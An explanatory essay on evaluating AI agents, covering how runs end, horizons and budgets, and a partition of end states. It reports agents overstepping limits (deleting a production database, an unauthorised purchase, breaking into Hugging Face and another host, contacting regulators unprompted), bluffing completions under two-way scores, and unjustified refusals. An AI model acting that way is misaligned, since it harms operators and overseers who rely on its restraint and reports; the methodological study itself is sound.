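# Classifying how AI agent evaluation runs end: success, failure, abstention, escalation and unfinished episodes

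## What a success rate leaves out

An AI agent is a program, today usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal by taking actions. It opens files, runs code, fills in web forms or sends messages, reads the result and picks its next step. Unlike a chatbot, which gives its answer to a person who decides what to do with it, an agent changes things itself. *AgentAtlas* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026) points out that evaluators therefore have to judge an agent's decisions and their effects as well as its final answer.

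An evaluation gives the agent a set of tasks, each with an instruction and a starting situation: the tools, information and permissions the agent has. An episode, or run, is one attempt at one task. It starts when the evaluator issues the task and lasts until the run ends or reaches the horizon, the point the evaluator has set in advance for observation to stop. Each run also has a budget, which limits the steps, tool calls, tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes), money or time the agent may use.

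When the agent finishes, a check establishes whether it met the goal. The check has to be independent of what the agent claims. On SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real software issues, the agent submits a patch, and the run succeeds if the patch passes a set of unit tests. The success rate, which is the usual headline figure for agents, is the number of successful runs divided by the total number of runs. Every other run counts as a failure, so the failures include very different events.

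### Ways for a run to end without success

The simplest kind of unsuccessful run is a wrong completion, in which the agent presents its work as done but the check fails. If the check passes, the run is a verified completion.

An agent abstains when it ends the run by explicitly declining to do the task. Suppose someone asks an agent to move a dental appointment to Saturday, but the practice is closed on Saturdays. The agent reports this and stops. Its abstention is justified because nobody could have done the task. If the practice were open on Saturdays and the agent hadn't checked, the same message would be an unjustified abstention.

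In an escalation, the agent hands the decision or the task to a person and takes no further action. For example, an agent that pays a firm's bills finds two invoices with the same number but different amounts, passes both to the bookkeeper and stops. A clarifying question during a run is not an escalation, because the run continues once the user answers. Mazaheri and Mazaheri give the example of a user who says "reschedule the meeting" when two meetings match. The agent can ask which one and then carry on.

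A run is unfinished if it reaches its horizon or budget before anything else ends it. For example, an agent comparing washing-machine prices might use the last of its fifty tool calls with three shops still to visit. It hasn't given a wrong answer or given up, and nobody knows how the run would have ended.

A success rate also omits out-of-scope effects, which are actions that change something outside what the operator authorised. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects real cases. An AI assistant from the coding company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, made a purchase without the required confirmation from its user.

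Whether an agent was right to stop depends on the task. A task is infeasible if the agent cannot complete it with the tools, information and permissions it has. Some infeasible tasks are deliberate tests, and others result from mistakes in building the evaluation, such as a missing file or an expired login. In both cases, no permitted sequence of actions leads to a pass.

### Two agents with the same score

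Two hypothetical agents, A and B, each attempt the same 100 tasks once. Eighty of the tasks are feasible and twenty are not. Each agent has 60 verified completions, so both have a success rate of 60%.

| End state | A, feasible | A, infeasible | A, all | B, feasible | B, infeasible | B, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified completion | 60 | 0 | 60 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Wrong completion | 12 | 18 | 30 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
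| Justified abstention | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 14 |
| Unjustified abstention | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Escalation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Out-of-scope effect | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unfinished run | 6 | 0 | 6 | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Both agents succeeded on 60% of the tasks and failed on 40%, but those figures describe them poorly, partly because twenty of the tasks were infeasible. The best possible score was therefore 80%, and each agent completed 75% of the feasible tasks. A reader who doesn't know about the infeasible tasks will think both agents weaker than they are.

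A and B also differ most on the infeasible tasks. B declined fourteen of the twenty and handed three more to a person. A declined none, wrongly reported eighteen as done, and on the other two changed something it had no authority to change. Scoring each run only as a success or failure gives all forty a zero.

The difference matters to whoever receives the work. Counting only verified and wrong completions, A presented 90 runs as complete, and 30 of them (one in three) were wrong. B presented 65, and five (one in thirteen) were wrong. A user of A who wants to catch the bad results has to check everything. Of B's 40 unsuccessful runs, 25 came with an explicit message that the agent was declining the task or handing it over. But someone has to deal with the eight escalations, five of which concerned tasks that B could in principle have done.

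A's four out-of-scope effects are its rarest kind of failure and quite possibly the most important. Rabanser and colleagues object to the success rate because a harmless formatting error lowers it as much as deleting files does. A's success rate would be 60% whether these four failures were deleted files or badly formatted dates.

That leaves sixteen unfinished runs, six for A and ten for B. Calling them failures is a guess about what would have happened next. If every unfinished run on a feasible task had gone on to pass, A would have ended at 66 and B at 68. If none had, both would have stayed at 60. So the tie between the agents depends partly on where the evaluator set the limit. (B's two unfinished runs on infeasible tasks could never have become verified completions, though they might have become abstentions, or something worse.)

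Two real systems can nearly tie on accuracy while one makes almost three times as many errors as the other. OpenAI's SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions, and *Introducing SimpleQA* lists three grades for the answers: "correct", "incorrect" and "not attempted". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on it. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% of the questions correctly, got 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly, got 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. Both models gave single answers without tools or side effects, so the comparison doesn't cover escalation or harm.

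There is some evidence that agent evaluations should report tasks that can't be completed separately. During a cybersecurity evaluation in 2026, OpenAI's agents set up an improvised message board and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's technical report, no model had ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the board came from those 198. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, calculates from these figures that a never-solved task was about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as a solved one. This is one incident, the ratio counts tasks rather than attempts, and a never-solved task isn't necessarily infeasible. Still, a success rate over all 898 tasks would not have shown that the unauthorised activity clustered around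 the never-solved ones.

### Why a two-way score rewards guessing

Suppose a verified completion earns one point and everything else earns zero. An agent is stuck and puts its chance of passing the check at *p*. Its expected score is *p* if it submits something anyway and zero if it abstains or escalates. Submitting therefore has a higher expected score whenever *p* is above zero, even at one in a thousand.

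Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prove a general version of this for question answering. If the grader gives every abstention zero and at least one other response a one, abstaining never has the highest expected score, whatever the test-taker believes about which answer is right. The set of possible responses is finite, so at least one of them must have some chance of being correct, and that response has a higher expected score than abstaining.

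An infeasible task breaks one of those assumptions, because no response deserves the point. If the check is perfect, a bluff and an honest refusal both score zero. The two-way score still favors bluffing when an agent can't tell which tasks are infeasible, because the agent loses nothing by bluffing on all of them and gains on the ones that turn out to be feasible. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) makes a similar argument about question benchmarks. On multiple-choice questions, a random guess strictly beats declining, and on open questions, an attempt beats declining as soon as the model has any signal above noise. Checks are also imperfect, and if a bluff has even a small chance of passing, bluffing has the higher expected score on infeasible tasks too.

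Suppose B's developer retrains it never to abstain or escalate, and it now submits something in all 25 of the runs where it used to stop. Eight of those runs were on feasible tasks. If one in four of these attempts passes, B gains two verified completions and six wrong ones. The other seventeen runs were on infeasible tasks, so they all become wrong completions. B now has 62 verified completions, 28 wrong ones and the same 10 unfinished runs. Its success rate has risen by two points, which moves it ahead of A, but it produces more than five times as many wrong completions as before.

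Developers choose training data, methods and finished models partly by benchmark results, so a score that gives no credit for abstaining can lead them to favour models that guess. Kalai and colleagues ran a small experiment in which four models answered each SimpleQA question twice, judged whether the two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. This safeguard reduced both errors and accuracy for all four models. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 71% to 61%, so a developer looking only at accuracy would have rejected the safeguard. But when the researchers subtracted a point for each wrong answer, the safeguard raised Gemini's average score from 0.43 to 0.52. The incentive to guess is more direct when a benchmark is also used for training. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* gives the example of reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where any response without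 a matching number earns no reward.

All of this evidence comes from question answering, so applying it to agents is an inference. The incentive to guess seems to carry over, because a guessed patch, like a guessed birthday, has some chance of being scored as a success, and an abstention has none. The consequences are probably worse with agents, because they act on their guesses.

### When one number is enough

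A single success rate has several advantages. Anyone can understand it, and two teams that run the same tests on the same outputs should get the same figure. Rabanser and colleagues, who criticize the measure, grant that it provides "a clean optimization target". It also doesn't require anyone to decide whether a refusal was reasonable or whether a task was possible.

Those decisions are hard to make consistently. Bouke had a second reader classify 22 reports of agent incidents without seeing the first reader's answers. The two agreed on whether the agent had stopped safely in 77% of cases, but on whether its task had been feasible in only 55%. Most disagreements about feasibility arose because the reports lacked this information, so better records would help. But a finer classification still requires judgement that a unit test avoids, which gives a developer who dislikes the result more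 grounds to dispute it.

The success rate also penalizes excessive caution. An agent that declined all 100 tasks would have no wrong completions and no out-of-scope effects, but it would score zero. B's three unjustified abstentions and five escalations on feasible tasks left users without something the agent was meant to provide, so they rightly earn no credit as completions. Any scheme that rewards restraint needs a safeguard against agents that refuse too often, such as pairing each infeasible task with a closely matched feasible one.

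Mazaheri and Mazaheri rightly say that benchmark metrics like the success rate "are not wrong; they are incomplete when used alone". The success rate is enough by itself, though, when every task is feasible, errors do little harm, and every run finishes. One example is a coding agent that works in a disposable copy of a project, on bugs that engineers have already fixed once, with a generous budget and tests that reject bad patches automatically. Every bug can be fixed, so the agent is never right to stop early. A wrong patch wastes only a test run, and the budget is large enough for every run to finish. An evaluator choosing between two such agents can learn nearly everything that matters from their success rates.

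A and B fail all three conditions, and so will most evaluations meant to inform decisions about real deployment, where requests are sometimes impossible and some mistakes are serious. Adding a "declined" category, as SimpleQA does, solves part of the problem. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) concede in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the paper behind OpenAI's article, that correct, incorrect and "I don't know" is an incomplete set. The gaps are larger for agents, because a three-way score has no place for an escalation, an out-of-scope effect or a run that hit its limit. Few published evaluations record these outcomes separately. Of the 102 that Bouke examined, 79 counted running out of budget as failure.

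## Defining the episode and its horizon before the first run

To tell an exhausted budget from a failure, an evaluator has to know when each run began, what could end it and what its limit was. Evaluators should make these decisions before the first run, because they can determine which agent ranks first, and someone who made them after seeing the scores could choose the winner. *SceneActBench* (2026), a test of agents that work on 3D scenes, scored saved stages of runs at limits from 10 to 150 steps. Overall scores rose by 12.0 to 27.7 points between the shortest limit and the longest, and the ranking changed as the limit increased.

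### Starting a run

*Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a standard software interface for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. Each episode begins with a reset command that puts the environment into an initial state. Similarly, an agent evaluator needs to restore the files, accounts and permissions from a saved copy before sending the instruction. Otherwise, the second run on a task may start with the first run's work half done, and results on repeated runs will depend on their order. An evaluator studying an assistant that works on one project for days can reasonably leave the old state in place, but then the whole sequence is the episode.

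The budget also needs a defined starting point, because the instruction may use some of it. Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, had agents repair short programs under token limits. For one set of 164 tasks, their tightest limit was initially 766 tokens, which was too few for a single model call on 24 of the tasks. They noticed in time and raised the limit to 1,000. Runs that end after zero steps indicate this mistake and contain no information about the agent.

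### Ending a run on purpose

The harness, the program that passes messages and actions between the agent and its environment, needs a rule for when the agent has finished. One option is to end the run at the first reply without a tool call. This works with almost any model and requires no special command. But a question to the user also contains no tool call, so the rule ends the run before anyone can answer. The evaluator then finds a cluster of very short failures that end with a question.

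*Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve* (Hsu and Lu, 2026) uses customer-service tasks in which a simulated customer releases one fact at a time, and only when the agent asks for it. The agent sends one message per turn and can end the episode only by sending a separate termination signal to a reserved recipient that never replies. Because messages to participants don't end the episode, the agent can ask as many questions as it needs, and any early stop is the agent's own action.

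An agent that must send a separate signal may finish the work without sending it. The run then continues to its limit, adding pointless steps after the goal has been met. *CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) counted the steps that agents took after the last action a task required. Across 15 models, the average ranged from 1.3 to 6.6 steps, on tasks with a stated budget of 20.

The harness also has to end the run when the agent signals that it is stopping. Bouke describes a cybersecurity evaluation in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort the task with a command. Because of a misconfiguration, the command did nothing, and the model tried to give up seven more times. A log of end states alone would make this look like an agent that refused to stop. It helps to test every end command with a scripted agent beforehand and to log attempts to stop separately from actual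 stops.

### Choosing what to count

An evaluator can measure how long a run has lasted in at least five units.

| Unit | What speaks for it | Sign that it was a bad choice |
|---|---|---|
| Step (one reply and any action in it) | Easy to count for every model | Agents that pack many tool calls into one reply get much more done per step |
| Tool call | Limits contact with the environment | Some runs make few calls but use enormous numbers of tokens |
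| Token | Follows the computation used | Wordy models hit the limit far more often, sometimes in mid-reply |
| Dollar | Matches what the operator pays | Results shift when a provider changes its prices |
| Minute | Matches real deadlines | The same model passes more tasks on a faster server |

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, set their web-search agents' budget in tool calls. Tool calls determine how much outside information an agent can gather, earlier studies had used them, and a sensible token budget for a task with many steps is hard to set in advance. Nabi and colleagues cite earlier work in which token use on identical coding tasks varied up to thirtyfold between runs, which supports the last point. Under their own token limit, if a reply went over, the run ended and the harness never tested the program in that reply, which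 may have been correct.

Minutes are a worse unit for comparing models because running times vary greatly with the provider and the setup. For this reason, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a regularly updated page from a research organisation that tests agents, gives no exact running times.

An evaluator can limit one unit and still record the others. Liu and colleagues limited tool calls but also calculated each run's cost by adding the price of its tokens to the price of every tool call. A run with 5 cents' worth of tokens and ten searches at 1 cent each costs 15 cents.

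Whatever the unit, it has to be the same for every agent and condition, because a rate per tool call cannot be compared with a rate per turn or per minute. Bouke found 17 different units in the 102 evaluations he examined.

### Placing the horizon

A horizon that is too short cuts off runs that were about to succeed. In *EpiBench* (2026), which tests agents on research tasks, raising the limit from 5 tool calls to 10 improved success across the models and sharply reduced errors from hitting the limit. Going from 10 to 15 made almost no difference to success, so the remaining failures had other causes. The best way to set a horizon is probably to run a small pilot and raise the limit until success levels off.

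One pilot task is not enough to set a step limit, because the limit's effect varies by task and by agent. In *SceneActBench*, going from 10 to 150 steps raised scores on camera tasks by 51.3 points on average, while scores on tasks with articulated objects changed by between −3.0 and +6.1. The reference solutions of Lai and colleagues take about 10 steps on average and 18 at most, so a limit of 20 looks adequate. Claude Opus 5 reached the limit in 3 of 600 runs, but Gemini 3.5 Flash reached it in 535. Gemini's pass rate of 3% therefore mostly reflects what it finishes within the limit, and does not show whether it needed more steps or had stopped making progress.

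A very generous limit removes the difficulty. Hsu and Lu allowed 300 turns, and the longest of their 864 trials took 150, so none of their failures were runs cut off by the limit. But runs with generous limits can use far more tokens. Nabi and colleagues found that a limit of 1,532 tokens lowered the share of repaired programs from 73.5% to 53.5%, but cut the tokens used per repaired program from 13,720 to 1,179. Even their "unlimited" runs had a hidden ceiling of 40,000 tokens, and a quarter of them reached it.

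The limit must also not depend on how a run is going. If someone stops the runs that look hopeless, the stopped runs are a biased selection. The evaluator then can't assume that they would have gone on like the others, and estimates of how likely each end state is at a given step rest on that assumption. Automatic rules can have the same effect. Lai and colleagues' harness ended 16 of 9,000 runs because the agent was repeating itself, and they sensibly recorded these separately from runs that reached the step limit.

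METR gives its agents a token limit and a time limit and checks afterwards whether the token budget was sufficient. That is a good habit. But if one agent turns out to have had too little, the evaluator should rerun all of them with the larger budget, or the comparison favours the agent that got the second chance. (METR's "time horizon" is something else: the length of task, in human working time, at which an agent succeeds with a given probability.)

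### Terminated and truncated episodes

Reinforcement learning distinguishes between termination and truncation. Towers and colleagues define termination as an ending that depends on the state of the environment, which usually means that the agent has succeeded or failed. Truncation is when a time limit stops an episode that could have continued. OpenAI Gym, the predecessor of Gymnasium, did not clearly separate the two.

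The difference matters because many learning algorithms estimate the value of each state, which is the total reward they expect from there on, with later rewards counting for less. After every step the algorithm moves its estimate towards a target. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, give the target for tasks that have no time limit of their own:

- if the environment ended the episode, target = *r*
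- otherwise, including when time ran out, target = *r* + *γ* × *v*(*s′*)

Here *r* is the reward for the step, *γ* is the discount factor, and *v*(*s′*) is the estimated value of the next state. Suppose the reward is 0, the discount factor is 0.99 and the next state's estimated value is 0.8. If the time limit truncated the episode, the target is 0 + 0.99 × 0.8 = 0.792. If the episode terminated, the target is 0. An algorithm that treats truncation as termination learns that a promising state is worthless because the time limit ended the episode there. Pardo and colleagues used the correct target to train a simulated hopping robot in 200-step episodes, and it learned to hop for at least a million steps.

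The exception is when the time limit is part of the task. Nothing after the limit counts then, so the target at the limit is *r* alone, and the agent should be able to see how much time is left. Towers and colleagues give the example of a car race over a fixed number of laps. If the race ends at the finish line, the agent loses nothing by driving in a way that would cause a crash just afterwards, but if the finish only truncates the episode, the agent should drive as though the race continued.

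In evaluation, too, the harness should record why a run stopped separately from how good the result was, because scoring every cut-off run as zero repeats the algorithm's mistake. The evaluator also has to decide whether the limit is part of the task. If a customer needs an answer within ten minutes, a run that takes longer has failed. If the limit only keeps the evaluation affordable, the outcome of a run that reaches it is unknown, and the evaluator must decide separately how to count it.

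An evaluator who credited an unfinished run with 0.792 of a success would be publishing a guess about the future as a result. A learning algorithm can use that guess because later experience corrects it. The two terms are also too coarse for sorting runs, since termination covers both success and failure.

### Telling the agent its budget

Knowing the step limit can change what an agent should do. Pardo and colleagues illustrate this with a game that has two states. In the first, the agent can stay and earn nothing, or jump to the second for a reward of 1. It cannot leave the second state, and each further step there gives a reward of −1. The best plan is to stay in the first state and jump on the last step, which requires knowing when that is.

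Some language-model agents behave much like this. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave agents questions to answer with a search tool that had stopped returning anything useful. When the prompt stated a budget of eight actions, three small models gave 51 to 79% of their answers on the eighth. When the researchers doubled the budget to sixteen, the answers moved to the sixteenth action and tool calls roughly doubled, but success did not improve. By contrast, *SCARCE* (2026), a study of coding agents that compete for shared resources, found that in later rounds, agents with close deadlines bid less and asked for less time than the others.

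Nabi and colleagues found a much smaller effect. They compared agents that were told about an enforced token limit with agents that had the same limit but were given an irrelevant sentence of similar length instead. The informed agents repaired 57.9% of the programs and the others 60.7%, a difference of −2.8 points (95% interval −6.2 to +0.7). The irrelevant sentence itself raised success by 7.2 points over no sentence at all, so without this control, announcing the limit would have looked like a gain of 4.4 points. Liu and colleagues found that a running display of the remaining budget raised accuracy, but they had no such control, and their display came with advice on how to use the budget.

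I think the two main results are compatible, because the tasks differ.

In the repair experiment, the harness tested every program as it arrived, so an agent lost little by not knowing which turn was its last. In the search experiment, an agent that hadn't answered by the last action failed. Both studies rely mainly on small open models, and stronger agents may react differently. An agent that knows its budget may still be unable to plan with it. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) had five frontier agents predict their remaining budget as they worked, and found a correlation of only about 0.35 between an agent's strength and its budget awareness.

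Bouke points out that rates measured at a disclosed budget remain valid for that budget, because the design fixed the limit in advance. They don't transfer to another budget, since the agent may pace itself differently. If agents know they have 50 steps, their first 25 steps are poor evidence of what they would do with a limit of 25. If they don't know the limit, the same runs show fairly directly what a limit of 25 would have cut off.

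Keeping the limit secret also has a drawback, because it leaves more runs unfinished. Without a stated budget, most of the agents that Zhang and colleagues tested kept searching until they ran out of actions. A reasonable rule is to disclose a limit that belongs to the task, withhold one that only saves money, and report whether the limit was disclosed. Of the 102 evaluations in Bouke's audit, 90 don't report this.

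### The horizon for agents A and B

The evaluator of A and B writes down the following before the first run:

- The harness restores the task's files, accounts and permissions from a saved copy and sends the instruction. The step count is then zero.
- A step is one reply from the agent, with at most one tool call. A question to the user uses a step, and the answer arrives before the next one.
- The agent can end the run with one of three commands: finish, decline or hand over. No other message from the agent ends it. The harness logs every attempt to stop, including any that fails.
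- The horizon is 50 steps for both agents and all 100 tasks. A command in the fiftieth step still counts. If there is none, the harness records that the limit ended the run.
- The harness records tokens, cost and minutes but sets no limit on them.
- Neither agent knows about the limit, which is there only to contain the cost of the evaluation.

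## Sorting every run into exactly one end state

The evaluator of A and B has settled when a run is over, but still has to decide how to label it. The categories must form a partition, meaning that every run fits exactly one of them. If some runs fit none, someone will drop them or force them into the nearest category. If some runs fit two, the results will depend on who did the sorting.

Lists of failure types often miss one or both of these requirements. In *UniACE* (2026), a framework for testing agents, a model has to choose at least one of six reasons for every failed run. One reason is getting stuck in a loop of useless actions, and another is reaching the maximum number of steps. An agent that loops until its steps run out fits both. An agent that rightly declined fits none of the six, but the model still has to choose one. *CocoaBench* (2026) covers the gaps with an "other" option,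 but its judge can give one run several labels and should include a category when in doubt. This is sensible for finding causes, because a run can go wrong in several ways at once. But the shares of runs with each label can add up to more than 100%, so they don't show how many runs ended in each way.

### How a run stopped and what it left behind

The simplest way to assign each run exactly one end state is to ask separately how it stopped and what it left behind. The harness log shows how it stopped. To find out what it left behind, the evaluator inspects the files, accounts and messages the agent could have changed.

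Agents can complete more runs on one task but produce useful answers more often on another. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) ran coding agents 2,160 times on each of four scientific tasks. They counted a run as complete if the agent submitted an answer in time, and checked separately whether the answer clearly beat a trivial one. On predicting how RNA molecules fold, 61.7% of runs were complete, and 8.7% of those failed the check. On estimating the redshift of galaxies, 76.3% were complete, but 53.8% of those failed. Overall, about 56% of the RNA runs produced a useful answer, compared with about 35% of the galaxy runs.

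The table combines six ways of stopping with three things a run can leave behind.

| How the run stopped | Goal met, nothing out of scope | Goal not met, nothing out of scope | Out-of-scope effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent submitted its work | Verified completion | Wrong completion | Out-of-scope effect |
| The agent declined | Unjustified abstention | Justified or unjustified abstention | Out-of-scope effect |
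| The agent handed over | Escalation | Escalation | Out-of-scope effect |
| The run hit a limit | Unfinished run | Unfinished run | Out-of-scope effect |
| A monitor or operator stopped it | Other | Other | Out-of-scope effect |
| The environment crashed | Invalid run | Invalid run | Out-of-scope effect, unless the crash came first |

The last column applies whether or not the agent met the goal. An agent can free up disk space by deleting somebody else's backups and still pass a test that only measures free space. The share of verified completions can therefore be lower than a benchmark's own pass rate.

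Justified and unjustified abstentions go in the same cell because whether an abstention is justified depends on the task. When building each task, the evaluator should decide whether it is feasible and permitted, before anyone has read a run.

### Rules for the hard cases

Several things can happen in one run, so the evaluator needs a rule for which of them counts. Under the first-event rule, the label comes from the first event in the log that can settle it, and nothing later changes it. Five kinds of event can settle a label. If two fall in the same step, the one higher on this list wins:

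1. an out-of-scope effect
2. a crash of the environment
3. a command from the agent to finish, decline or hand over
4. a stop by a monitor or operator
5. the horizon or budget running out

An out-of-scope effect determines the run's label even if the harness lets the run continue. Otherwise, an agent could break into a server, decline the task two steps later and count as having abstained. Bouke applies the same rule to a real case, in which an Anthropic research model compromised a host, realised that the host had nothing to do with its exercise, and stopped its attack. Because the model stopped only after compromising the host, the stop doesn't count as safe. The drawback is that this model gets the same label as one that carried on, so the evaluator should record what happened after the effect in a separate field.

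Ties are rare for A and B, but harnesses that allow several tool calls in one reply will produce more of them. Out-of-scope effects rank above crashes because the effect is real either way and the agent may have caused the crash.

A command's name doesn't always match the run's end state. If an agent sends "finish" with a message saying it couldn't do the task, the run is an abstention, because a wrong completion requires the agent to present its work as done. A handover counts as an escalation only if it goes to someone the operator has authorised. In a test that Anthropic described in 2025, a Claude model contacted regulators and the media on its own initiative, which Bouke classifies as an out-of-scope effect.

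The "other" category is for runs that a monitor or operator stopped and for endings nobody foresaw. The evaluator should note the reason for each run, as *CocoaBench* requires its judge to do. If more than a few per cent of runs are classified as "other", the scheme probably needs another category in the next evaluation. A and B had no runs in "other" and no invalid runs.

Events that don't end a run need their own fields. The most important is the blocked attempt, in which the agent tries something out of scope and a barrier stops it. Bouke cites a study in which one model attempted a prohibited action in 23 of 25 runs and succeeded in 3. Counting only effects would give 3 and miss most of the behaviour, while counting attempts as effects would give 23 and hide that the barriers mostly worked. Only 23 of the 102 evaluations in Bouke's audit distinguish attempts from effects even partly.

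Other useful fields record clarifying questions, failed attempts to stop, whether the goal was met at the end, and how serious any damage was. Mazaheri and Mazaheri recommend recording the kind of mistake separately from its impact, since the same wrong tool argument can be harmless in one run and leak private data in another.

### Six runs, labelled

The following runs are invented. The rules are those for A and B, including the horizon of 50 steps.

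1. The agent has to raise the price on 40 product pages. It changes 38 and sends "finish" at step 31. Nothing outside the shop has changed and nothing has crashed, so the command settles the label. The check finds two old prices, which makes the run a wrong completion. A field for partial progress can hold the 38.
2. The agent has to free 20 gigabytes in a project folder. At step 9 it deletes a colleague's backups from another folder. At step 12 it declines, explaining that the project can't get any smaller. The deletion came first, so the end state is an out-of-scope effect, and the refusal goes into the field for later events. Someone who read only the last message would have recorded an abstention, possibly a justified one.
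3. The agent has to book a meeting room. The correct booking exists from step 11, but the agent keeps reopening the calendar until step 50. It has sent no command, so the limit settles the label and the run is unfinished. A separate field records that the goal was met.
4. The agent has to refund a customer €900, which is more than it may pay out. At step 6 it tries anyway and the payment system blocks it. This changes nothing, so the evaluator records a blocked attempt and reads on. At step 8 the agent passes the case to the duty manager, who is authorised to decide. The run is an escalation.
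5. The agent has to cancel a newsletter. The cancellation goes through at step 5, but the page shows an error. At step 7 the agent declines because the site seems broken. The task was feasible, and in fact done, so this is an unjustified abstention with the goal met.
6. The agent has to email a report. The test mail server crashes at step 20, and at step 22 the agent declines because it can't send mail. The crash came first, so the run is invalid, although the agent was right. If the evaluator had planned the outage as part of the task, the same message would have been a justified abstention.

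Run 3 is the most debatable. The room is booked, and whoever needs it can use it. But the user doesn't know it's booked, and an agent that keeps acting may undo its own work.

The problem can be very common. In *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), a study of agents that act in simulated surroundings, InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal in 399 episodes but never reported it in 201 of them. It mostly kept moving around instead. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to report only four times. The researchers found little sign that the unreported successes had run out of time, so a longer limit probably wouldn't have helped. *LifelongAgentBench* (2025) lists a similar failure, in which the agent does the operations but never submits its answer. The benchmark logs this as a run that reached the task limit.

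Evaluators differ in how they classify these runs. Wiedmann and colleagues give no score to a run without a submission. *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a test of agents that write code to control a simulated robot, counts a run as successful if the robot did the task, whether or not the agent reported it. Counting these runs as successes is reasonable if a machine also checks every result in deployment. If a person is waiting for a message, "unfinished" describes what that person experiences. A separate field for whether the goal was met lets a reader calculate the success rate both ways.

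### What earlier schemes were built to show

Evaluators have sorted runs for years, mostly to answer narrower questions. *AgentBench* (2023) tested 27 language models in eight environments to find out why the models of the time made poor agents. It gave each run one of five finish reasons: complete, context limit exceeded, invalid format, invalid action, or task limit exceeded. The finish reasons varied greatly by task. The model broke the required format in 53.3% of database runs, 64.1% of household runs ended with an invalid action, and 82.5% of runs on lateral-thinking puzzles exceeded the task limit.

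Every run gets exactly one of these finish reasons, but they only describe how the run stopped. "Complete" means the run ended normally. On operating-system tasks, 75.0% of runs were complete, while the best model, GPT-4, succeeded on 42.4%.

In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how search agents fail as their context (the text a model has in front of it) fills up. They sorted runs into four end states: the agent gives up, gives an answer despite doubts stated in its reasoning, gives a confident answer, or gives no answer because it hit a limit. They then split the runs in each state by whether they were correct. On BrowseComp, a set of hard search questions, GLM-4.7 and MiniMax-M2.5 had similar accuracy, at 33.8% and 36.0%. But GLM-4.7 gave up on 38.6% of runs, while MiniMax-M2.5 gave up on only 5.2% and ended 48.2% with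 a wrong answer despite stated doubts.

The end states also showed a drawback of summarising context. When the researchers had Qwen3.5-397B summarise its context at intervals, its accuracy on BrowseComp rose from 35.0% to 46.6%. The share of runs that ended in giving up or in a doubtful wrong answer fell from 53.4% to 2.4%, but the share with no answer rose from 0% to 38.0%. The summaries kept the agent searching, and many of the longer searches never finished.

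Someone has to read the model's reasoning to separate doubtful answers from confident ones. Developers of closed models usually encrypt that reasoning, so Xia and colleagues could only study open models. Both kinds of answer count as submissions in the partition above, and the agent's doubts belong in a separate field.

Mazaheri and Mazaheri's six control decisions (act, ask, refuse, stop, confirm and recover) are meant for judging what an agent should do at a given moment, and most of them don't end a run. "Stop" covers finishing the task, finding it impossible, and noticing that further action would be pointless or unsafe, so five of the six invented runs would end in "stop". The other never reached a final decision.

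WebArena-Verified is a revised version of WebArena, a test in which agents use websites. The original accepted "N/A" as the answer to tasks that couldn't be done. ServiceNow's *Handling of Unachievable Tasks* explains that an agent could earn credit with "N/A" after barely looking. The agent must now choose a specific status code, such as "not found" or "permission denied", that exactly matches the expected one. There are five codes, so a blind guess has roughly a one-in-five chance of being right.

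Exact matching only works if the codes don't overlap, and I suspect these do. In ServiceNow's own examples, a user who lacks the admin role to delete a project gets "permission denied", while a user whose role can't open the billing page directly gets "action not allowed". A careful agent could easily swap the two and fail both tasks.

Bouke's scheme is the closest to the partition in this section. An attempt ends in authorised completion, safe stopping or scope escape, or else the run continues. He built it to study how the risk of an out-of-scope effect grows as an agent keeps trying, and its formulas are useful for estimating rates when limits cut runs short. The scheme merges abstention and escalation, which makes sense for studying that risk because either one ends it. It puts unverified claims of completion in a residual category, so an evaluator who wants to know how often an agent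 delivers bad work has to divide the scheme further.

The next table gives one plausible reading of how three of these schemes would label the six runs.

| Run | This partition | *AgentBench* | Xia and colleagues | Bouke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Two prices missed | Wrong completion | Complete | Confident answer | Residual |
| 2. Deleted backups, then declined | Out-of-scope effect | Complete | Gives up | Scope escape |
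| 3. Booked, never reported | Unfinished run | Task limit exceeded | No answer | Continuing at the limit |
| 4. Blocked, then handed over | Escalation | Complete | Gives up | Safe stop |
| 5. Cancelled, but declined | Unjustified abstention | Complete | Gives up | Safe stop |
| 6. Mail server crashed | Invalid run | Complete | Gives up | Safe stop |

### Who assigns the label

A harness can record how a run stopped without any judgement, but the run's result is harder to determine. An evaluator can check the state of the environment, accept the agent's claim, or have another model judge the result from the transcript.

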